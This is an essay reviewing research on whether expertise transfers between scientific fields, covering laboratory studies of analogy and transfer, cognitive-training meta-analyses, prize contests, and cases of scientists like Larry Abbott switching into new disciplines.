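The best-known evidence that expertise is limited to one field comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, although later experiments with more players found that a small one remains. The master had learned to recognize groups of pieces that often occur together, rather than having an exceptional memory in general. According to Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist* (2017), expert players know tens of thousands of these groups, and this knowledge is hardly any use outside chess.

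Knowledge also affects how people see a problem. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked undergraduates and physics doctoral students to sort mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that mentioned the same objects, such as springs or slopes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle that solves them, so a block on a slope might go with a ball on a spring because conservation of energy solves both. *Expertise in Problem Solving* adds that novices tend not to know when to use the physics they have learned.

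To test experts outside their own subject, James Voss and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests and to explain how they would increase production. Political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union spent much of their time working out what the problem was, proposed a few general solutions and supported them with long chains of argument. Political scientists who specialized in other regions also analyzed the problem first and proposed a few general solutions, but their arguments were short. Chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates. Both groups skipped most of the analysis and suggested many specific fixes.

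The chemists' poor performance may not be evidence against far transfer. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. It is hard to build a long argument about collective farms without knowing how they work. The task was also closer to policy than to science, so the chemists had little chance to use what they did know.

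In *How Experts Solve a Novel Problem in Experimental Design* (1993), Jan Maarten Schraagen chose a task closer to research. He asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors from other areas of psychology worked as systematically as specialists in the senses, and more systematically than graduate students. But specialists who rated the designs thought the outsiders' designs were much worse. They were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

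### Psychologists outside their specialty

Schunn and Anderson went further by letting participants run experiments and learn from the results. The participants were four professors who studied memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of professors had similar experience and publication records, but the memory researchers had published an average of 20 papers on memory, compared with 1.5 for the others.

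Everyone had up to 40 minutes to explain the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. Schunn and Anderson gave them two theories. In the first, people link what they learn to their surroundings and mood at the time, so sessions spread over several days create more varied links, and at least one is more likely to match the conditions of the test. In the second, people forget material more slowly if they have met it at long intervals, because they may not need it again for a long time.

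Participants tested the theories in a computer-simulated laboratory. They could set six variables, including the interval between study sessions, the delay before the test and the type of test, and the program calculated how much people would remember. Its results contradicted the first theory and mostly agreed with the second. The table compares the groups, with the students divided by their scores on a mathematics admission test.

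| Behavior | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Higher-scoring students | Lower-scoring students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke basic rules for choosing values (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Described a variable's effect correctly | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
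| Ran an experiment in which nearly everyone remembered everything or nothing | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

The psychologists from other areas kept most of the skills of a good experimenter. They designed experiments to test the theories, varied no more than about two things at a time, and chose values far enough apart to make a difference. Half the students tried to vary more than four things at once. The outside psychologists were also as good as the memory researchers at seeing when the effect of one variable depended on another, and rarely mistook random variation for a real effect.

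The outsiders did not know which details matter in research on memory. Spacing helps people recall a list of words, but in the simulation it made no difference on an indirect test in which people complete words from their beginnings. The memory researchers varied the type of test more often, presumably because they knew many results depend on it. The outsiders also often chose study intervals and test delays of very different lengths, although the second theory makes its most distinctive predictions when the two are similar. Although the outsiders ran sound experiments, they were less likely to reach the right answer. All four memory researchers worked out that the first theory was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did.

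Mathematical ability made little difference to the students' overall performance, even though the two groups' test scores averaged 728 and 586 out of 800. The professors had probably learned their skills from years of research, and raw ability did not substitute for that experience.

Schunn and Anderson's groups had only four and six professors, so they used a lenient statistical standard, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Social psychology and memory research have far more in common than physics and biology do, although Schunn and Anderson argue that the two specialties have different questions, theories, journals and conferences. The simulation also supplied the question, the theories and the variables, which a newcomer would normally have to find. A physicist in a biology laboratory would probably have less of an advantage over students than the outside psychologists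 had, and a pure mathematician may never have designed an experiment.

### The fortress and the tumor

A scientist may know a method that solves a problem in another field and still fail to notice that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker ones would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. If healthy tissue can withstand 10 units and the tumor dies at 40, for instance, five rays of 8 units each will meet at the tumor with a combined strength of

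*5 × 8 = 40*

Fewer than one student in ten solved the medical problem without help. Other students first memorized three stories, one of which described a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass, so he divides his army and sends a small group along each road. Of 12 students who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved the medical problem. Of 15 who weren't told this, only three solved it, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that just one of them had used the story. Even among students who read only the fortress story, only about 40 percent solved the problem before receiving a hint.

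In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison and again found that a hint helped significantly. Students who got no hint remembered the story just as well, so forgetting does not explain their failures.

An old solution can also lead people to a bad new one. In another experiment, students had to work out for themselves how the general might take the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another, ten later suggested spreading the rays over time, compared with three of the other 21. This would not help, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumor. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students later rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.

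Students had minutes to find the connection, while a scientist may think about a problem for years. Salvador Luria saw the similarity between bacterial mutations and a slot machine without a hint, but he already knew the biological problem well. A newcomer must learn enough about a problem to recognize its structure before an old method can come to mind. *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, a 2026 discussion of learning research by The Learning Scientists, similarly reports that people transfer knowledge better as their thinking becomes more like an expert's. Newcomers may therefore get more use out of their old skills in their third year than in their first.

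### From algebra to physics

How people learn a method also affects how easily they recognize new uses for it. In *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, Bassok and Holyoak (1989) compared two school topics that use the same mathematics. In algebra, pupils study sequences of numbers that rise by a fixed amount, and in physics, they study objects whose speed rises by a fixed amount each second.

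Suppose that a boy's weekly allowance is 50 cents and rises by 25 cents on each of his next nine birthdays. It will reach

*50 + 9 × 25 = 275 cents*

A train traveling at 30 meters per second that gains 5 meters per second in each of the next seven seconds will reach

*30 + 7 × 5 = 65 meters per second*

Six able ninth-graders learned an algebra topic and six learned a physics topic. The next day, each group tried problems from the other topic without being told that the two were related. The algebra group used the method they had learned on 13 of 18 physics problems. The physics group used theirs on only two of 18 algebra problems, both solved by the same pupil.

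The physics pupils still got nearly all the algebra problems right, but often by a slower method. One problem asked for the total length of nine metal rods that increase evenly from 6 to 10 feet. The quick method is to multiply the number of rods by the average length:

*9 × (6 + 10) / 2 = 72 feet*

The physics pupils had learned an equivalent formula for distance, but most added the rods one at a time. They took almost twice as long as the algebra pupils did on the matching physics problem. So someone who fails to transfer a method may still solve the problem, but less efficiently.

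Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to what each group had learned to ignore. In algebra, a letter can stand for anything, and years of word problems teach pupils that it doesn't matter whether a question is about marbles or money. In physics, the letters stand for speed, time and acceleration, and pupils learn to check that an object is moving in a straight line before they use the equations. The algebra pupils saw the train as another example of a steadily rising number, while the one physics pupil who made the connection had to work out step by step that a tree's diameter corresponded to speed.

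In a second experiment, college students learned the algebra from examples on a single subject. Those whose examples were all about motion later used the method on 85 percent of problems about money or people. The difficulty in carrying the method over therefore came from learning the equations as facts about motion, not from studying motion problems.

Abstract methods also become harder to apply when people pay close attention to the new subject. In a third experiment, pupils who had learned the algebra used it on 59 percent of the physics problems after either a general introduction to physics or almost no introduction. Those who had first read five pages explaining the concepts of motion used it on 35 percent.

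Teaching abstract rules works best with examples. Bassok and Holyoak describe earlier research in which training in formal logic did little to improve people's reasoning on its own but helped when combined with a few sample problems. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that teaching abstract rules with examples, in subjects such as statistics and algebra, can lead people to use the rules elsewhere without prompting.

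Mathematicians may therefore have an advantage in recognizing new uses for their methods, because they learn those methods without tying them to a particular subject. Physicists can acquire the same flexibility by using one equation for pendulums, electric circuits and atoms. John Hopfield could treat neurons like magnets because the mathematics did not depend on what the interacting parts were. But the school problems were already in a form that suited the method. A short algebra course does not teach what is often the harder step in research, which is turning a vague question into a precise one without leaving out what matters.

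### Can training raise general ability?

Some psychologists have hoped for broader transfer, in which a demanding activity improves general abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that help with everything else. Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or trained their working memory. The trained children outperformed comparison groups on other cognitive and academic tests by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. On an IQ scale, the chess difference would be about five points.

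Most of the gain from music and working-memory training disappeared when the comparison group was given another activity. Without one, children learning the violin, for example, may do better simply because they expect to improve or enjoy doing something new. Music training produced a gain of 0.25 standard deviations over children who did nothing, but 0.03 over children with another activity. For working-memory training, the gains were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess experiment gave the comparison group another activity, and its gain was 0.10.

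Practice did improve performance on similar tasks. Children who trained their working memory gained about 0.45 standard deviations on other memory tests, whichever comparison group the researchers used. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a later analysis by Sala and Gobet, found larger gains on tests that more closely resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

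In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined meta-analyses covering children, adults and older people, and several kinds of training, including video games. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far-transfer effect was zero, with no real differences between programs or age groups. They argue that many of the positive results in individual studies were probably flukes, because a typical experiment had about 20 people per group, too few to reliably detect an effect of plausible size. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) likewise found almost no far transfer in 50 studies of a commercial memory-training program.

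Sala and colleagues conclude that it is an invariant of human cognition that skills acquired by training do not generalize. This claim is too broad if it covers methods like the ones Bassok and Holyoak taught. Algebra helped with the train problem because both problems used the same equation, while chess and arithmetic share very little. The meta-analyses are strong evidence that a career in physics does not make people better thinkers in general, but they provide little evidence about whether a physicist's mathematics is useful in biology.

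### Trained skill and selected ability

Able people may keep their general ability when they change subject, even though training does not raise it. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. Teaching chess has little or no effect on these scores, so the likely explanation is that able people are more inclined to take up chess and do well at it. Sala and colleagues similarly explain that people who excel in several fields do so because their general ability lets them learn each one faster, even if nothing they learn in the first helps with the second.

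The same argument probably applies to mathematics and physics, which select strongly for reasoning ability. An employer who hires a Fields medalist gets that ability, minus some decline with age, even if none of the medalist's theorems are useful in the new job.

But eminence is an imperfect guide to general ability, because it also depends on luck, knowledge and talents specific to the field. Suppose that general ability has a correlation of 0.5 with success in each of two fields and that nothing else carries over. Scientists whose success is three standard deviations above the average in the first field would, on average, be 1.5 standard deviations above it in ability. Their success in the second field, once they had learned it, would average

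*3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean*

This is better than about 77 percent of researchers in the second field, which is good but far less exceptional than their earlier success. The correlations are invented, and two highly mathematical fields might have more in common than general ability. Still, the example shows how outstanding people can be well above average in a new field but no longer outstanding.

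### What scientists take with them

Formal tools seem to carry over best, such as the network theory that Éva Tardos brought to game theory. Standards of proof should carry over too, since a gap in an argument is a gap in any subject, but they are most useful where people have already stated the problem precisely. Even elegant mathematics gives a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong assumption, as George Gamow's genetic code did. Habits of testing, such as changing a few things at a time and checking whether chance could explain a result, helped Schunn and Anderson's outside psychologists and probably help most scientists with experimental training.

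Knowledge of what matters in one field does not carry over to another. Max Delbrück relied on Luria for it, and Francis Crick and James Watson relied on the chemist who shared their office. The psychologists who designed the cola study could not deduce which of their methods would fail in practice. Scientists rarely publish their failed methods, so newcomers can't learn about most of them by reading.

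## When do newcomers do better than specialists?

Some sociologists and economists think that knowing less than specialists can be an advantage for newcomers. According to the outsider hypothesis, newcomers don't hold the shared assumptions that keep specialists from seeing some solutions, and they bring tools that nobody in the field has tried. The sociologist Joseph Ben-David wrote in 1960 that inventions usually come from outsiders, who are "not bound by professional customs and traditions." Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh later called this advantage "focused naïveté."

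*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) illustrates the idea with the search for a way to find longitude at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable method. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could supply one, but John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy but an expert on clocks, so his success is better evidence that newcomers benefit from bringing tools the specialists don't use than that they benefit from knowing less about the field.

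Psychologists have shown in the laboratory how experience can hide a solution. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jugs. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest and pouring off the rest:

*127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100*

After five problems of this kind, Luchins gave people others that also had a much shorter solution. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili report in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* that nobody who had practiced on all five problems found the shorter way. When Luchins warned people to be careful after the same practice, more than 60 percent found it. Specialists may therefore be able to escape some habits without an outsider's help.

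### The X-ray astronomers

In *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), Gieryn and Hirsh studied the scientists who built up X-ray astronomy, a field that took off in 1962. They found no consistent tendency for marginal scientists, those at the edge of the field or the profession, to be the innovators. Dean Keith Simonton argued in *Is the Marginality Effect All That Marginal?* (1984) that they had dismissed the effect too readily. Roger Handberg also published a response, and Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both.

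The dispute was partly about measurement. A scientist can be marginal by discipline, but also by age, university or training. Suppose researchers test six unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing to matter by luck. The chance that at least one appears to matter is

*1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%*

Someone who looks for support in any one of the six measures will therefore often find it, while someone who requires all six to agree will usually reject the hypothesis.

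Data on X-ray astronomers could not show much about how newcomers compare with established specialists, because the field had hardly any specialists in the early 1960s. Many of its pioneers were physicists who had studied cosmic rays. The data could show whether contributors from more distant fields did more original work, but they leave out people who tried to contribute and failed. A better test needs a record of unsuccessful attempts, and prize contests come closer to providing one.

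### Contests for unsolved problems

InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and offer prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems posted there by 26 companies. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after trying for years. The average prize was about $30,000. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution. The companies judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them, and paid 59 people for solving 49 of the problems.

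Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated how far the problem was from their field of expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for other differences, such as hours spent, Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people further from the problem's field were more likely to win.

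The reported effect is a 3.3 percent increase in the odds of winning for each step on the scale. At that rate, moving from one end of the scale to the other would raise a 12 percent chance of winning to only about 14 percent, although the model's coefficients imply a larger effect. The estimate is also fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when people who had worked in teams were excluded.

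The comparison group was people who had submitted losing solutions, not the companies' own specialists, who had already failed to solve the problems. Few contestants were complete outsiders. The average distance rating was 2.9, and 4 meant the boundary of a person's field, so the typical contestant was still inside it. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success would fall again at very large distances, but people who felt that far from a problem probably never entered.

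### After a star scientist dies

Outsiders may have good ideas for a field but stay away because of who is already there. The physicist Max Planck complained that a new scientific truth triumphs only when its opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by studying what happened after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

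After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The rise among non-collaborators was greatest for the most cited work, with about 38 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations and no increase in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on different and more recent literature.

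These results are good evidence that capable outsiders had been staying away, especially since the pattern was similar when stars died suddenly. They are weaker evidence that outsiders outperform specialists, because Azoulay and colleagues did not compare the two groups' success rates. The outsiders also moved only a short distance between fields. A typical subfield contained fewer than 100 papers, and the authors whom the researchers could identify taught at American medical schools or had federal health grants, so many of the outsiders had come from another part of biomedicine.

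### Papers for a distant audience

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) looked for successful work across much larger distances. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, along with physics papers and patents, to build a model that predicts which topics and journals scientists will combine next. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. They also measured how far each new paper's journal was from its authors' earlier publications, and they call a move across an unexpected distance a surprising expedition.

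In biomedicine, about 35 percent of papers by researchers who had ventured most surprisingly into another field ranked among the 10 percent most cited of their year, 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. An unusual mix of people on a team, or authors with unusually varied careers, made less difference.

This finding and the pivot penalty can both hold because they rest on different measures. Hill and colleagues compared a paper's references with its authors' earlier references, while Shi and Evans compared the journal with the authors' backgrounds. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal but mostly cites the same physics literature as before has made a small pivot by Hill's measure but a long expedition by Shi and Evans's. Newcomers may do best when they bring familiar methods to an audience in a distant field.

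Publication also filters out failures. Suppose specialists attempt 100 papers, publish 80 and have eight hits, while newcomers attempt 100, publish 20 and have seven hits. Among published papers, the newcomers' hit rate is

*7 / 20 = 35%*

compared with 8/80 = 10 percent for the specialists. Per attempt, however, the newcomers do slightly worse, at 7 percent against 8 percent. Editors who accept only the very best work from strangers would produce this pattern. The numbers are invented, but Hill and colleagues did find that preprints with large pivots were less likely to reach publication.

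### Fast and slow fields

A field's pace also affects who does well in it. Teodoridis and colleagues studied this using the collapse of the Soviet Union, the same natural experiment that Borjas and Doran used. Soviet mathematicians had been largely cut off from colleagues abroad, so the collapse suddenly gave mathematicians elsewhere access to many unfamiliar results in the subjects where the Soviets were strongest. For example, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician then told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

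Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 areas of pure mathematics before the Soviet collapse. Generalists had published more widely, though an even split between two areas was enough to qualify. The researchers classed the areas in which Soviet mathematicians had been strongest as fast-moving and the rest as slow-moving. The table shows how each group's citation-weighted output changed after 1989, with the change for generalists in slow-moving areas set to 100.

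| Group | Slow-moving areas | Fast-moving areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

In slow-moving areas, specialists fell 22 percent behind generalists. In fast-moving areas, they moved ahead by a factor of

*90 / 63 ≈ 1.43*

or 43 percent. Most of this reversal came from generalists doing worse in fast-moving areas, rather than from specialists doing better. The pattern also held in Japan, where no one had documented any immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs probably does not explain it.

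Teodoridis and colleagues argue that when few new ideas arrive in a field, specialists gradually use up the good combinations of the ideas they have. Someone who knows another area can then supply new ideas. When new ideas arrive quickly from within the field, specialists have plenty to work with, are the first to understand them, and become more attractive as collaborators. In fast-moving areas, specialists gained collaborators relative to generalists after the Soviet collapse.

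Newcomers to a fast-moving field must also catch up while it keeps growing. Suppose a newcomer can read 200 papers a year and has 600 to read. If the field adds 50 important papers a year, catching up takes

*600 / (200 − 50) = 4 years*

If the field adds 150 papers a year, a newcomer needs 12 years to catch up. Newcomers don't need to catch up when a field changes so radically that the old papers stop mattering, as happened in physics with quantum mechanics.

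The generalists in this study had already published in the areas concerned, so they were not newcomers. *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, by Risha, Lin and colleagues, also studied people with broad experience and found that teams of generalists were 31 percent more likely than teams of specialists to write highly disruptive papers. It used the disruption index, which Larrègue and Gingras have criticized. Even if the advantage is real, a lifelong specialist who has just changed fields does not yet have such broad experience.

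### A thousand attempts against one

Contests favor newcomers partly because only the best attempt matters. Suppose a specialist has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, and each of 1,000 outsiders has a 0.5 percent chance. If the outsiders' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

*1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%*

The outsiders as a group will almost certainly solve the problem, which the specialist alone probably won't. But the specialist is 60 times as likely to succeed as any one outsider, and it would take 72 outsiders to match the specialist's chance.

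InnoCentive's results follow this pattern. An average of 241 people opened each problem, for a total of about 40,000 openings, and 75 submissions won. Only about one opening in 530 led to a prize, but the companies got solutions to 30 percent of their problems.

Newcomers can win many contests if enough of them try, even though researchers usually do worse when they move away from their earlier work. Among the 1,000 outsiders, about five win, a success rate of 0.5 percent. Newcomers can do this without having more spectacular successes than specialists, and large pivots are in fact especially rare among the most cited papers. An employer who hires one newcomer gets only one attempt, so the success rate is more relevant to that decision than the number of winners.

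Having many outsiders try a problem helps less if they all lack the same knowledge. If there is a 50 percent chance that a problem requires knowledge none of them has, even a million outsiders cannot have more than a 50 percent chance of solving it. Failed attempts also take time, and contestants who lose are not paid for theirs. InnoCentive's contestants spent an average of 43 hours on a solution, so 1,000 of them would spend more than 20 working years in total.

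The sponsor must also be able to recognize the right answer. Of 1,000 answers from outsiders, about five are right and 995 are wrong. If the judges mistakenly accept 1 percent of the wrong answers, they will approve about ten of them along with the five right ones. The chance that an approved answer is right is then

*5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 33%*

which is hardly better than asking the specialist.

### Conditions that favor newcomers

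Newcomers have a better chance when someone else has stated the problem clearly. InnoCentive's staff helped companies describe each problem in two or three pages that scientists in other fields could understand, with criteria for judging the answers. Contestants did not have to decide which question to ask, a step that usually requires a specialist's knowledge. The computer scientists who took up game theory also started with precisely defined models.

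Newcomers also have a better chance when the specialists are stuck. Companies had little reason to offer prizes for problems that their own scientists could easily solve, so the contests mostly left out cases in which specialists would have won. The generalists' advantage in slow-moving areas of mathematics may have a similar cause, if the specialists there had run short of new ideas.

A newcomer who already has a suitable method has much less to learn. In one InnoCentive contest, a company and its outside advisers could not work out the toxicological significance of an abnormality in their research. A protein crystallographer, who studies the structure of proteins, solved the problem with methods common in her field. Contestants with fewer scientific interests were also somewhat more likely to win, which suggests that specializing in something helped.

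Nearly three-quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. The losers did so about as often, so having earlier work to build on was not enough to win. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on a solution, or about three weeks of full-time work, compared with 33 hours for the others. Three weeks is long enough to adapt a familiar method but far too short to learn a new field.

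Newcomers also benefit when they have little to catch up on, either because the field moves slowly or because it is young, as phage research was in the 1940s.

In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, outsiders seem to have avoided competing with famous rivals. Their papers increased by 13 percent after the death of a highly cited star, but by only 4 percent after the death of a less cited one. The study found little sign that stars had used formal powers to keep outsiders away. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review federal health grants, and only three had recently edited journals.

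The colleagues left behind may have had more control over whether outsiders entered. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent where few or none of a star's collaborators sat on grant panels. They did not increase where more collaborators sat on panels, although this estimate is imprecise. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter subfields whose members worked closely together or shared a narrow set of ideas.

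InnoCentive avoided some of these obstacles by hiding contestants' names. Among survey respondents, seven of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that exclusion from the scientific establishment may have given women fresh perspectives, but also that women may have entered only when they were confident of their solutions.

Outside contests, formal rules can exclude newcomers before anyone looks at their ideas. According to Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, many fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health limit applicants' age or the time since their degree. Such limits would rule out many established scientists who want to retrain.

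## Does working with insiders make the move easier?

Unlike InnoCentive's contestants, scientists who switch fields usually have to find their own problem. But they can get help from an insider, a researcher already established in the new field, as Max Delbrück did from Salvador Luria. There is fairly good evidence that such help is useful, but it is harder to say how useful, because insiders choose whom they work with and bring their own ideas.

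### What an insider supplies

Some questions are open because nobody has tried to answer them, and others because many people have tried and failed. A newcomer can't easily tell the difference from journals, but an insider often can. Suppose a newcomer has ten ideas, each of which would take two months to test, and an insider knows that six of them have already failed. One conversation then saves

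*6 × 2 = 12 months*

Insiders can also spot a mistake early, as Rosalind Franklin did when she saw Watson and Crick's first model of DNA.

Insiders know things about methods that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that no laboratory built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built a working laser. Advice from people who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough.

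Reviewers may also judge a paper more favorably when it carries an insider's name. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known researcher. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the other author's. Eminent scientists may need this help less than doctoral applicants, who seemed to benefit from a recommender in the new field, but their reputations may carry no weight in a field far from their own.

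### Talking about a field without practicing it

Newcomers can't use an insider's knowledge until they understand what the insider is saying. Collins and Robert Evans use "interactional expertise" to mean the ability to talk competently about a field without practicing it, and "contributory expertise" to mean the ability to do the work. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they argue that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists over a long period, and that books alone aren't enough.

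Collins tested the idea on himself after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and one of the physicists each answered seven questions about the subject in writing, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

This test was small, and answering questions is easier than thinking of good ones. But it suggests that newcomers can be useful in discussions well before they can run an experiment. In the laser study, however, people who could only talk about the laser could not teach others to build it. A newcomer who needs to learn a method should therefore find an insider who uses it.

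### How Larry Abbott learned neuroscience

Larry Abbott received his doctorate in physics in 1977 and became a professor of physics at Brandeis University in 1988, according to a McGill University biography. He was established but not senior when he changed fields. *Longing for Faster Results, Theoretical Physicist Turns to Neuroscience* (Retzky, 2015) reports that he had realized he might wait decades to see the results of his work in particle physics.

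Abbott had taken only one biology course, but he had studied the simplified neural networks that interested physicists at the time. A physics student suggested he visit Eve Marder, a neurobiologist at Brandeis who worked on a small circuit of lobster neurons. Symmetry's *A physicist in the neurobiology lab* dates the visit to 1988, while McGill dates the start of his move to 1989. A postdoctoral researcher showed him the equipment, which played the neurons' electrical activity through a loudspeaker. Abbott told Symmetry that he left knowing he wanted to do neuroscience and that he "was terrified."

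He then spent about a year between the two professions, working with Marder every day. He recalled in *Scientist at Columbia's Zuckerman Institute Wins Prestigious Brain Prize* (2024) that she taught him the language of neuroscience. He found the culture harder to learn than the vocabulary and compared the change to moving to a foreign country.

One of the first results came in 1990, when Abbott, Marder and Thomas Kepler published a paper in *Science* on model neurons. It showed that an electrical connection to a quiet neuron can make a rhythmic one run either faster or slower. In 1993 Abbott and Marder, with two colleagues, described the dynamic clamp, which lets an experimenter add an artificial electrical component to a living neuron. A computer repeatedly measures the neuron's voltage *V*, calculates the current that the component would carry, and sends that current into the cell. For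 a channel with conductance *g* and a resting point *E*, the current is

*I = g × (V − E)*

If *g* is 10 nanosiemens, *E* is −80 millivolts and the neuron is at −50 millivolts, the current is 10 × 30 = 300 picoamperes. When the neuron falls to −60 millivolts, the computer reduces the current to 200 picoamperes. The neuron therefore behaves as if it had a new channel, and the experimenter can see what that channel does.

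Abbott said that the method came from two people approaching the problem from different sides. Theorists had long used such equations in simulations, while Marder's laboratory had living neurons and knew how to record from them. Hugh Robinson and Nobufumi Kawai independently published a similar method in the same year, so the collaboration was not the only possible route. Many laboratories now use the method.

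Abbott joined the biology department in 1993, published with Marder for more than a decade and later shared the 2024 Brain Prize, a leading award in neuroscience. Marder thought Abbott succeeded partly because he paid attention to what people in the field were thinking about. He applied his mathematics to questions that biologists already cared about.

He took about two years to publish a first paper and five to produce a widely used method, close to the typical times for the physicists who entered molecular biology. Daily help from an insider evidently did not make him much faster than other successful switchers. But most of them had help from insiders too, so we can't tell from his case how long he would have taken alone.

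### Inventors who teamed up with experts

A better test is to compare newcomers who had expert partners with newcomers who did not, as Arts and Fleming (2018) did for inventors in *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*. They measured a patent's novelty by whether it combined technologies that nobody had combined before, and its value by how often later patents cited it. Inventors who entered new fields produced patents that were more novel but less valuable. The loss of value was smaller when they worked with experts in the new field or drew on its scientific literature.

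Arts and Fleming gave each pairing of an inventor and a firm its own constant. A constant for the inventor alone would leave a problem. An inventor might leave a small company for a famous one, change fields at the same time and get more citations because of the new employer's resources. With a constant for the inventor at each firm, the estimate depends only on differences among the patents that one person filed at one company. In simplified form,

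*value = constant for this inventor at this firm − a × new field + b × new field with an expert*

Suppose, for illustration, that an inventor's patents average ten citations in a familiar field, six when the inventor works alone in a new field, and nine when the inventor works there with an expert. Then *a* is 4 and *b* is 3, and working with the expert cuts the loss from four citations to one.

Inventors might still have entered new fields because their old ideas were running out, so Arts and Fleming also used a change in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Michigan had banned enforcement of these agreements since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, while replacing an old antitrust law. Inventors in Michigan who wanted to change employers now had a reason to change fields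 as well, since a company in another industry was not a competitor. Arts and Fleming again found that entering new fields raised novelty and lowered value.

The legal change is an imperfect natural experiment. It could have lowered the value of patents in other ways, for example by separating inventors from colleagues who knew their work. It also made inventors less willing to change jobs, so those who did may have been unusual. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Fleming had found earlier that job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to other states that did not enforce the agreements.

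More importantly, the law pushed inventors into new fields but did not assign them expert partners, so the evidence that experts reduce the loss is correlational. Experts may agree to work only with the most promising newcomers, which would make their help look more effective than it is.

A joint patent also reflects the expert's ability, so an employer would learn little from it about how good the newcomer is. If the expert in the example would have averaged 12 citations with another expert, the patent with nine citations is a gain of three for the newcomer and a loss of three for the expert. An employer who wants good patents would therefore also need to know what the expert could have done instead.

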